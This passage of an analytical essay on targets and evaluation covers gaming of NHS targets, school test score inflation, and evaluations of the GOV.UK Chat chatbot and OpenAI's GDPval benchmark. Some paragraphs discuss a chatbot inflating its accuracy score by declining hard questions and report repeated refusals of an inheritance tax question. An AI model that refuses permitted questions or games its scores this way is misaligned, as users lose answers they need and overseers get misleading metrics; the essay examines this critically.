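It is harder to establish whether faster ambulances saved lives. The target was based on research into cardiac arrest in Scotland, where 6 per cent of patients reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that reaching all of them within eight or five minutes would raise this to between 8 and 10 per cent. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, which would help them meet the target but leave rural patients worse off. Bevan and Hamblin suggested also counting how many patients' hearts the crews had restarted. If response times improved but that number did not, there would be a problem with either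 the reported times or the target.

### What hospitals did to meet their targets

Hospitals had more ways to cheat, and some of them seriously harmed patients. Bevan and Hood describe a large hospital that met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. Accident and emergency (A&E) departments had a target of four hours from arrival to departure. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, which prevented those ambulances from answering other calls. Another target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, so one hospital put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

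National auditors reported in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. From such investigations, Bevan and Hood estimated that between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed a target. No one audited the figures systematically, so these percentages depend on where inspectors looked. Bevan and Hood suspected that ministers did not want thorough checks.

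Patients reported longer waits in A&E than hospitals did. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said that they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, and those who answer surveys may differ from those who do not. Even so, a gap of 19 points is a reason to question whether the target changed much other than what hospitals recorded.

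### Patients who leave just before four hours

When researchers plotted how long people spent in A&E, the number leaving peaked at four hours. Bevan and Hood list this peak as a sign of gaming, but a target that works can also produce one. Most of the patients it helps would otherwise have stayed a little over four hours, so many of them will leave just before the limit.

In a hypothetical department without a target, 100 patients would leave during their fourth hour and 60 during their fifth. With a four-hour target, 150 leave during the fourth hour and ten during the fifth. These counts would be the same whether doctors treated 50 patients sooner, clerks entered false times for them, or doctors sent them to a ward mainly to end their recorded wait. Staff might also delay patients who could have left after two hours, since they would still meet the target. The shape of the distribution can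 help to detect such delays, because there would be too few departures in the earlier hours and as many as before in the fifth. It cannot distinguish a shorter wait from a false entry, which requires information about what happened to the patients.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated the target's effect on both waits and deaths. They extrapolated from waits that the target was unlikely to affect to estimate the distribution of waiting times without it, then compared this estimate with the actual distribution. They also compared affected patients' treatment and survival with their expected treatment and survival without the target. The target shortened affected patients' time in A&E by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital. Deaths among affected patients fell by 14 per cent.

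False entries cannot keep patients alive, so if the estimate is right, many of these waits really were shorter. But hospitals also admitted more patients to wards, and the extra care there might have saved them. In the draft of the paper, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) concluded from the severity of patients' conditions and the crowding of hospitals that the shorter waits, rather than the extra care, very probably saved lives. The study's main weakness is that every English hospital had the target, so the economists had to infer from a curve what would have happened without it, whereas Propper and colleagues could observe another country.

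The four-hour target therefore seems to have both distorted medical decisions and saved lives. The extra admissions cost money and took up beds, so the peak at four hours is a reason to investigate further, but it does not show whether patients would have been better off without the target.

### No Child Left Behind and the second test

No Child Left Behind required American states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. Each state wrote its own tests and decided what score counted as "proficient". Schools had to meet rising targets for the proportion of proficient pupils, reaching 100 per cent by 2014. The targets also applied separately to groups such as poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and the main ethnic groups, so a school could fail because one group missed its target.

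The penalties applied to schools that received federal money for poor pupils, and they grew with each year of failure. After two years a school had to let pupils transfer elsewhere, and after three it had to pay for tutoring. Further failure meant replacing staff or the curriculum, and eventually the district had to plan to restructure the school, which could mean dismissing most of the teachers or turning it over to new management.

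A test covers only a small part of what pupils should know. Pupils who answer 40 well-chosen questions correctly can usually answer many others, but this is less certain when teachers concentrate on topics and question formats that come up every year. If a state's test always asks for the area of a rectangle and never of a triangle, a class that practises only rectangles will score higher without knowing much more geometry. Researchers use the term "score inflation" for the part of a gain that does not carry over to other tests of the same subject.

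A second test of the same subject, with no consequences attached to the results, can expose it. Teachers have no reason to prepare pupils for that test, so its results should reflect what pupils have learned in general. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) suits this purpose well because it tests only a sample of pupils in each state, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and no school or pupil receives a score.

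In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools according to their results on a new state test. Koretz and Barron (1998) report in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* that fourth-grade reading scores on the test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's reading scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) did not improve. In mathematics, gains on the state test were about four times as large as those on NAEP.

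Such a gap may arise because the two tests cover different parts of the subject, in which case pupils could have learned something real that only one of them measures. Pupils may also make less effort on a test that does not count. Comparing changes over several years removes any difference that stays constant, but it does not help if pupils start trying harder on one test when penalties are introduced.

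### The Chicago study and the national study

Chicago introduced penalties several years before the federal law. From 1996–97, pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade who fell below a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills had to attend summer school, and had to repeat the year if they failed again. The city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their posts. It put 71 elementary schools on probation in the first year.

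In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2005) compared results after the reform with the city's earlier trend and with those of other large Midwestern cities. Scores on the Iowa test rose sharply in both subjects. Chicago pupils also took a state test that carried no comparable penalty, and the policy did not improve younger pupils' scores on it. Jacob analysed the Iowa test question by question and concluded that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from greater effort by pupils. Teachers also placed more children in special education, held some back before they reached the grades with penalties, and spent less time on science and social studies.

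Some teachers cheated. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched Chicago's results for classes with unlikely runs of identical answers and large gains that vanished the following year. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms every year, and that it responded strongly to small changes in incentives. Cheating on this scale is too rare to explain the city's overall gains, but the method would miss more discreet cheating.

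Pass marks caused a further distortion, similar to the attention English hospitals paid to patients near the four-hour limit. A school judged by its pass rate gains nothing by helping a pupil who will fail anyway. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, both after the Chicago reform and after the federal law.

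In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2011) used NAEP results to test whether the law raised only state test scores, as the Chicago study might suggest. The law applied everywhere, so they had no group of states without it for comparison. Instead, they used the states that had already been penalising schools for poor results, where the law changed less. For both these states and the rest, they extended the trend in scores from before 2002, measured how far later scores departed from it, and compared the two departures.

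By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 59th percentile. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved somewhat, mainly among low-achieving pupils, but fourth-grade reading scores showed no sign of a gain. State tests and NAEP share some content, so practising for one may help a little with the other. But NAEP has no penalties, and the fourth-grade mathematics gain on it is hard to explain without some real learning.

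The threat of penalties may not explain all of the improvement. In a related paper for the Brookings Institution, Dee and Jacob (2010) estimated that the law also raised school spending by nearly $600 per pupil. The comparison states also had to comply with the new law, and if they improved because of it, the estimate of its effect is too low.

The findings of score inflation in Chicago and better mathematics across the country are compatible. The Chicago policy came earlier and penalised pupils as well as schools. A target can also produce both learning and score inflation in the same classroom, and a second test gives an estimate of how much of each there is.

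### Where the two systems stand now

The American target became hard to defend as its 2014 deadline approached. By 2011 about half of all public schools were missing their required progress, including many that few people would have called failing. From 2012 the federal government exempted more than 40 states from the main requirements, and in December 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act. Pupils still take the annual tests, but states now set their own goals and largely decide how to deal with poor results. They must judge schools on at least one measure besides test scores and graduation rates, and must still identify the lowest-performing 5 per cent of schools that receive the federal money.

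On NAEP, the scores of the weakest pupils had begun to decline before the pandemic, and in 2024 average reading scores in fourth and eighth grade were two points lower than in 2022. Some commentators blame the weaker penalties. The timing is suggestive, but most states relaxed the penalties within a few years of one another, while children were acquiring smartphones and schools were recovering from budget cuts. The United States therefore offers no comparison as clear as the one between England and Scotland.

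England abolished star ratings after 2005 but kept many of the targets. It has missed its main standards for A&E and planned treatment for about a decade, so keeping a target does not necessarily keep waits short. Ambulance services dropped the eight-minute limit in 2017. Under the standards that the East of England Ambulance Service lists, crews should reach the most urgent cases in seven minutes on average, and nine out of ten of them within 15 minutes. Using an average removes the special incentive to arrive at 7:59 instead of 8:01, although the 15-minute limit creates a smaller incentive of the same kind. *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, in Public Finance, quotes the medical director of NHS England's prediction that the reform "will end the culture of hitting the target but missing the point". Wankhade, Murphy and Heath, in *Access to emergency services inquiry*, told a House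 of Lords committee that evaluation had improved somewhat, but that response times still dominated it at the expense of quality and patients' outcomes.

In September 2025 the government returned to ranking trusts publicly. The *NHS Oversight Framework 2025/26* (NHS England, 2025) places hospital, ambulance and other trusts in separate league tables, which NHS England updates every quarter. A trust's position depends on its average score across measures that include waits, patient safety and finances. The framework also places trusts in four main groups, and a trust running a deficit cannot normally rise above the third, however quickly it treats patients. The best trusts get more freedom over spending, while the worst face intervention and their senior managers may lose pay.

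There is little evidence so far on what the tables themselves have changed. They covered every English trust from the start and coincided with a promise to restore the 18-week standard by 2029, so a fall in waits could have several causes. Researchers could again compare England with Scotland and Wales, but someone would first have to make the waiting lists comparable. The experience with the older ratings suggests that a trust's rank may be a poor guide to its medical care. Bevan and Hood cite a study of adult intensive care that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its treatment.

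## GOV.UK Chat: an evaluation loop in a public service

GOV.UK Chat is an AI chatbot that answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other government services, using only the guidance on the British government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built a prototype in July 2023 and launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. In between, it repeatedly defined what a good answer was, measured the answers and changed the system. GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent. Nothing suggests that its managers risked dismissal over these scores, as managers in English hospitals had over theirs, so the temptation to falsify them was weaker. But GDS was evaluating its own system, and it needed good results to justify a launch.

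### How the chatbot answers a question

GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) illustrates the prototype with a small business asking whether it must charge value added tax (VAT) to customers in Italy who buy a service online. A language model on its own might answer from its training data, including old tax rules. GOV.UK Chat instead uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them.

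A transparency record that DSIT, the government's science and technology department, published in October 2025 describes the preparation. GDS removes pages that are likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000 of the site's 700,000. It divides these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A question then goes through four stages, which GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains in more detail:

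1. Question routing: software rejects questions that contain phone numbers or other personal data, and a safety check blocks inappropriate ones. A language model sorts the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer.
2. Retrieval: the system finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and moves the more current and authoritative ones up the list.
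3. Generation: a language model writes an answer from these passages and cites them. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer.
4. Safety checks: a language model examines the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The user then sees the answer with links to its sources.

Each stage can fail separately. If retrieval finds the VAT rules for goods when the question was about services, the model may summarise the wrong page accurately, and improving its instructions will not help. The team therefore tests the parts one at a time as well as together. Its published software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, runs a set of questions through one component and compares the results with the expected outputs.

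### Six criteria and three kinds of evaluation

GDS judges the whole system by six criteria:

- groundedness, meaning that the answer keeps strictly to the retrieved passages
- relevance and answer rate, which cover whether the chatbot deals with the question and handles out-of-scope questions correctly
- factual accuracy, checked against GOV.UK
- factual completeness, meaning that no necessary detail is missing
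- reliability, or consistent answers and performance
- reputational safety, which concerns the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

The VAT example shows why groundedness and accuracy need separate scores, because a faithful summary of the wrong page is grounded but does not give the business the right rule.

GDS uses three kinds of evaluation. Automated evaluation compares the chatbot's answers with a golden set of "ideal answers", partly by using LLM judges. The judges' measures include factual precision and factual recall. If an ideal answer contains five facts and the chatbot makes four statements, three of which match, its precision is three-quarters and its recall three-fifths. Manual evaluation relies on subject experts. In 2024, for example, specialists at HMRC, the tax authority, scored answers for accuracy, according to GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*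 (2024). The third kind is automated monitoring of live conversations, which flags possible problems for a person to review. In all three, the team reads conversation logs and failed answers, and it names this error analysis as one of its main lessons.

Each change was supposed to improve at least one criterion without harming the others. This is a sensible defence against the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, in which effort moves to whatever the employer measures and rewards. But random variation makes the rule difficult to apply literally. Suppose a change improves accuracy and has no effect on the other five criteria. If chance alone is equally likely to push each of those five scores up or down, at least one will fall in 31 cases out of 32. The team must therefore tolerate small declines, which can add up over a series of changes. GDS does not state how large a fall it accepted.

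Speed is not among the six criteria, so the rule allowed answers to become slower as they became more accurate. The average answer in the latest tests took 10.7 seconds, which GDS admits is slower than it would like. It attributes this to choosing accuracy over speed at a time when the best new models were more powerful but slower than earlier ones.

### Do 76 and 90 per cent come from the same test?

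GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls 76 per cent its "earliest benchmark" and 90 per cent its latest figure "across all topics". It gives no date, question set or scoring rules for the earlier figure. The tests themselves changed considerably over the period:

| Stage | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, late 2023 | 1,000 invited users | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini |
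| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 users, who asked 2,670 questions | Claude Sonnet 4 |

GDS recruited business users for the prototype, according to a team member's reply below its *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024). It offered the website pilot on selected business pages, while the app pilot covered government guidance in general. If the 76 per cent comes from one of the early business tests, the two figures are based on different kinds of questions. Questions about business tax may be harder than questions about renewing a driving licence, so part of the gain could then come from an easier mix of questions.

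The rules for rating accuracy may have changed too. Assessors now rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS explains that many "inaccurate" answers dealt with only some aspects of the question, so the headline figure seems to combine accuracy with completeness. If the early tests were more lenient, the real improvement is larger than 14 points. Without the earlier rules, nobody outside GDS can tell whether that figure is too high or too low.

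Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show how much the loop contributed, because the language model changed twice. GDS credits both its data scientists and "advances in the underlying AI models". It could separate their effects by testing the old and new systems on the same questions, each with both the old and new models. If the old system scored 85 per cent with the new model, for instance, most of the gain would have come from the model. But the loop also contributed to the choice of model. The product manager, Sam Dub, wrote in a reply to a reader that the team had tested a range of models and chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed.

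DSIT's record states that the team used its ideal answers only for evaluation, not to train a model. But a team can also fit a system to such answers by rewriting the system's instructions, so they are not necessarily a held-out test. The pilots guard against this better, because members of the public asked questions that the developers had not seen when they built the version being tested.

### What 50 answers can show, and what 1,338 can

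During the app pilot GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. It does not say outright that the 90 per cent comes from this review, but it is the obvious candidate. The size of the sample determines how much of a score could be due to luck in which questions people happened to ask. If a share *p* of *n* answers is accurate, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

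For a golden set of 50 questions and a score of 90 per cent, the square root is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 0.042, and the margin is 8.3 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly lie between about 82 and 98 per cent. (With only five wrong answers the formula is rough, and a more exact method gives 79 to 96.) For 1,338 answers the margin is 1.6 points, giving a range of about 88 to 92. The larger sample has almost 27 times as many answers but is only about five times as precise, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

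The margin of error on the difference between two scores is wider than on either score alone, because both contain error. If GDS had measured 76 and 90 per cent on two separate samples of 50, the 14-point gain would have had a margin of about 14.5 points, so chance could just about explain it. With two samples of 1,338, the margin would be under three points. As with the email assistant, running both versions on the same questions would narrow the margin.

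These calculations treat every answer as independent. In the app pilot, each person asked an average of about four questions, presumably often on related subjects, so the true margin is somewhat wider than 1.6 points. A large sample also does not correct for a lenient assessor or an unrepresentative group of users.

There is much less evidence about what users thought. GDS reports that 73 per cent of app users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64 per cent were satisfied. It lists 45 survey responses for the app pilot, which fits both percentages (33 out of 45 is 73 per cent, and 29 out of 45 is 64 per cent). Allowing for sampling error, the true figures could be anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent for usefulness and 50 to 78 per cent for satisfaction. The respondents were also only 7 per cent of the pilot's 641 users and may not be typical.

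These figures are also surprisingly close to those for the 2023 prototype, when nearly 70 per cent of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful and just under 65 per cent were satisfied. The samples are too small and too different to rule out a real change in either direction. But if accuracy did rise by about 14 points, users' ratings barely changed. This is plausible because somebody who asks whether she owes tax usually cannot tell whether the answer is right. Speed is easier for users to judge, and in an experiment with 144 people GDS found that satisfaction rose when it simulated faster answers.

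### Declining the hard questions

GDS reports an answer rate of 88 per cent for in-scope questions. A chatbot can raise its accuracy by declining the questions it is most likely to get wrong, so neither accuracy nor answer rate means much without the other. For example, if people ask 100 in-scope questions and the chatbot would get only four of the 12 hardest right, declining those 12 would avoid eight wrong answers but also withhold four right ones.

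| | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | No answer | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 83 | 17 | 0 | 83% |
| Declines the 12 hardest | 79 | 9 | 12 | 90% |

In this example, declining to answer raises the chatbot's accuracy by seven points, although fewer people get an accurate answer. GDS does not say how it calculates accuracy. If it counts only the answers given, as in the example, about 79 per cent of in-scope questions in the app pilot received an accurate answer.

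Declining to answer is not necessarily gaming. In the example, declining denies four people an accurate answer and spares eight an inaccurate one, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right one does good. That seems likely for a question about tax penalties. GDS says that no answer is better than a misleading one. It also counts the answer rate among its criteria, so a version that improved accuracy only by refusing more often should have failed the team's rule. After the website pilot, GDS tried to reduce unnecessary refusals by having the chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous. However, it has given no earlier answer rate to compare with the 88 per cent.

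The rate also depends on which questions count as in scope. After the launch, the consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The chatbot refused three times, and again when the tester rephrased the question. If GDS classes this as a request for advice, the refusals are correct and do not lower the answer rate, but they count as failures if GDS classes it as a question about published tax rules. English ambulance services had similar freedom to decide which calls were life-threatening.

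### Since the launch

GDS made the chatbot available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and announced it on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that the chatbot had shown "the same level of performance" as in the pilot. GDS gives no accuracy figure or sample size to support the performance claim. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, so little more than 1% had tried the chatbot before the announcement.

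A minister had told the House of Lords in March that GDS assessed the chatbot's effectiveness through user testing and "independent evaluation". Her written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions work on safeguards with the government's AI Security Institute and with Anthropic, which supplies the language model, but names nobody independent who had checked whether the chatbot's answers were accurate. GDS also reports that its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts it counted during the two pilots to trick the chatbot into producing something harmful or inappropriate, though it could count only the attempts it noticed.

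Outside experts soon found mistakes. Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, asked whether a £1,000 pay rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, but parents lose it once their income passes £100,000. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* also quotes the minister for digital government, who called the chatbot "much more accurate than the human context". LBC reports no figures for that comparison. Testing it would require call-centre staff and the chatbot to answer the same questions and be marked by the same rules.

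The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the chatbot with common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises a full and correct answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But the chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked about repaying a winter fuel payment and got a confident "No", though other income could have taken the total past the £35,000 threshold. The answer later recommended checking that threshold, but a reader who stopped after the first line would miss this advice.

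LITRG judged the chatbot to be less than 90 per cent accurate on tax, but it published no score and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. People who test a chatbot also tend to choose questions that might catch it out, so their examples show that serious errors occur but not how often. LITRG could still be right, because the 90 per cent figure is an average across topics, and tax is one of the three subjects people ask about most. If a quarter of questions concerned tax and the chatbot got 75 per cent of them right, it could still reach 90 per cent overall by getting 95 per cent of the others right. Publishing accuracy by topic would show whether it does worse on tax.

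Some errors may come from the source material. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the chatbot draws on general guidance and not on HMRC's technical manuals. An answer can therefore agree with every page available to the chatbot and still omit a rule that matters to the person asking. As Which? points out, taxpayers remain responsible for paying the right amount, and the chatbot's repeated warnings make it hard to blame a mistake on its advice. GDS found in 2023 that some users dismissed such warnings because they trusted GOV.UK.

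### A benchmark for other chatbots

GDS says its chatbot outscores widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. The Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, tested consumer and other general-purpose models on such questions, but not GOV.UK Chat. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model wrote 22,066 questions and expected answers from GOV.UK pages, imitating the way people ask for help on internet forums. Three people checked a sample of 100.

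The researchers recorded refusals separately and scored only the remaining answers. They used a small language model to split each answer into single claims, then ran it again to check whether the expected answer supported each one. The F1 score combines precision and recall. If an answer makes 12 claims and nine of them match the ten facts in the expected answer, its precision is 0.75 (9/12), its recall is 0.9 (9/10) and its F1 is 0.82. GDS's assessors would probably mark the same answer as inaccurate, so an F1 of 0.82 does not mean 82 per cent accuracy.

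Without worked examples, the 11 models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87. They refused at most 1.4 per cent of questions, and the quality of each model's answers varied widely. The low refusal rate matters for GDS's claim because a chatbot that leaves 12 per cent of in-scope questions unanswered will look better than one that attempts nearly all of them, unless the comparison treats refusals the same way for both.

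The scores may be too high. The best model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, made on average nearly 17 more claims than the expected answer contained. If an expected answer has 12 facts and the model makes 29 claims, about 22 of them must count as supported for a score of 0.87. Either the model restated the same facts in different ways or the judge accepted claims that were not in the expected answer. Majithia and colleagues report that their judge agreed closely with people on a sample of 100 outputs, but agreement between LLM judges and experts varies by task.

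### Does it save people time?

The government wants the chatbot to save people time and reduce demand on its helplines. Its press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026) states that some call centres take about 100,000 calls a day and that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. Accuracy is only a proxy for this goal, because GDS found in the pilots that some people wanted someone to look at their own tax record, which the chatbot cannot do.

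The evidence on time saved is mixed. Pilot users told GDS that the chatbot was quicker and, in some cases, saved them a phone call. But DSIT's record, drawing on the website pilot, describes it as faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK and only "comparable" to the site's existing search. The launch figures count users and questions, which could rise without any fall in calls. GDS could measure the effect on helplines by offering the chatbot to a random half of new app users and counting how many in each half later phoned.

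### The American plan for agency evaluations

The US federal government is trying to develop evaluation methods that many agencies can share. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. Their work centres on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to GSA, CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work, and together they will produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies. This would spare those agencies from inventing their own criteria the way GDS did. But a shared checklist cannot supply the expert answers for a particular job, and someone at each agency will still have to examine the system's failures.

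GSA says the goal is to help agencies adopt AI faster, more securely and with greater confidence. Those aims can conflict, since a useful evaluation will sometimes show that an agency should not adopt a system. When they announced the agreement, neither GSA nor NIST specified what score a system must reach or what happens if it falls short. The plan is also too new to have produced results comparable with those of the British pilots.

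NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the partners will create tools for measuring performance after deployment, which was also the subject of a separate NIST report that month. A test before launch cannot measure this, because both the questions and the correct answers change. On 6 April 2026, 11 days after GOV.UK Chat appeared in the app, new reporting rules took effect for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. An ideal answer that experts had approved in March could be wrong by then, and a chatbot that correctly retrieved the new guidance would lose marks for not matching it.

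## GDPval: turning office work into a test

The experts who checked GOV.UK Chat could compare its answers with published guidance. Much office work has no such reference, because two good accountants will write different reports from the same accounts. For GDPval, published in 2025, OpenAI therefore asked professionals which of two pieces of work they preferred, one by a person and one by an AI model. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), because OpenAI drew the tasks from the largest sectors of the American economy.

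### From an occupation to a task

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP, including manufacturing, finance, health care and government. Within each sector they looked for the occupations with the highest total earnings that consist mainly of computer work. They took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had a language model label each task digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, weighted by frequency, importance and relevance. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

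OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years' experience in these occupations (the average was 14) and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. For each task, an expert supplies a request like one from a manager or client, any files needed, and a deliverable, the finished piece of work. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe one task for an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. She must prepare a quotation in Excel for a prospective client, using a spreadsheet of prices and certain World Health Organization standards that she has to look up.

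Reviewers examined each task five times on average. The expert revised it until it was realistic and a colleague in the same occupation could complete it from the materials provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

### Blind comparison

To score a model, OpenAI gives it the same request and files. Another professional from the occupation then ranks the model's work against the expert's without knowing which is which, and explains the choice. One comparison takes over an hour. For each of the 220 public tasks, OpenAI collected three attempts per model and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders could sometimes guess the author because OpenAI's models often used dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally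 referred to itself by name.

OpenAI also measured inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges give the same work the same verdict. It scores a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defines the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Experts' agreement with one another averaged 70.8 per cent. OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5 to imitate the experts, and its agreement with them averaged 65.7 per cent.

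Agreement of 71 per cent is lower than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree 50 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects taste, since graders judged style and layout as well as correctness. The automated grader fell only five points short of that figure, but it agreed less well with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that language models often favour their own output. Both problems make it a doubtful way to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's.

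### Scores, and what a win is worth

The best model in the first results was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which is some reassurance that OpenAI had not tilted the test. Graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. The paper gives win rates of 12.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 39 per cent for its GPT-5. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 the top score was 74 per cent (60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties), for GPT-5.2 Pro. They considered GDPval closer than the other two tests they reviewed to saturation, the point at which scores are too near the maximum to separate better models from worse.

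More recent scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, does not include GDPval in its table of professional tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs an adaptation called GDPval-AA and reports the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would be expected to win about 44 per cent of their direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, which may have made Astra's work somewhat worse. In the version that Brand and Burnham examined, a language model judged AI systems only against one another, so nobody could work out from the ratings how often a system matched professionals.

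A win rate also counts all losses equally. OpenAI asked other experts to sort GPT-5's losses by severity. In nearly half of the ratings, they called the model's work "acceptable but subpar". In about 26 per cent they judged it unfit for use, and in about 3 per cent they found catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23 per cent, they thought the model's work was better.

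Checking takes up much of the time that a model saves. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times faster than an expert, but an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a model's attempt, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. Suppose that she lets GPT-5 try once and does the task herself whenever the attempt is not good enough, which happens 61 per cent of the time. She then spends, on average,

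4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

a saving of about 11 per cent. With GPT-4o she would have been slower than without any help. The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because she redoes everything that falls short of the expert's work, even if a client would have accepted it. But it also leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that she fails to notice.

### What work must be like to be measured

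OpenAI could build GDPval because it chose work that suits a test. The table lists five requirements for measurement, each with a kind of office work that meets it and one that does not.

| Demand | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Preparing a quotation from a price list | Looking after a client for ten years |
| An observable result tied to the quality of interest | Reconciling a bank account, where the totals must match | Talking a board out of a bad takeover, since nobody sees the loss it avoided |
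| Judges who agree | Checking invoices against agreed rates | Choosing a slogan |
| Enough comparable instances | Processing routine insurance claims | Moving the head office to another city |
| Conditions that match real use | Transcribing a recorded meeting | Settling a quarrel between two colleagues |

OpenAI defined the tasks clearly by putting everything relevant into the request, and graders considered 89 per cent of the tasks well specified. In an office, finding out what somebody wants is often a large part of the job. To test whether models could do this, OpenAI cut the requests in an earlier version of GDPval to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

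Graders judge a document before anyone has used it. A price quote can be accurate and well presented and still lose the customer. This hardly matters for some work, such as reconciling an account, where the reconciled account is the whole purpose. But the quality of a sales forecast depends on how closely it matches later sales.

GDPval's 220 public tasks are enough to compare models from different years, because sampling error on a score near 50 per cent is at most about seven points either way. But each occupation has only five of these tasks, so a single task can move an occupation's score by 20 points. Showing that AI now outperforms one profession but not another would take many more tasks.

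Patwardhan and colleagues state that GDPval excludes work that depends on private data, companies' own software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Tasks can also become less realistic over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 per cent of the public tasks assume a date that has since passed. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

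### Construct validity

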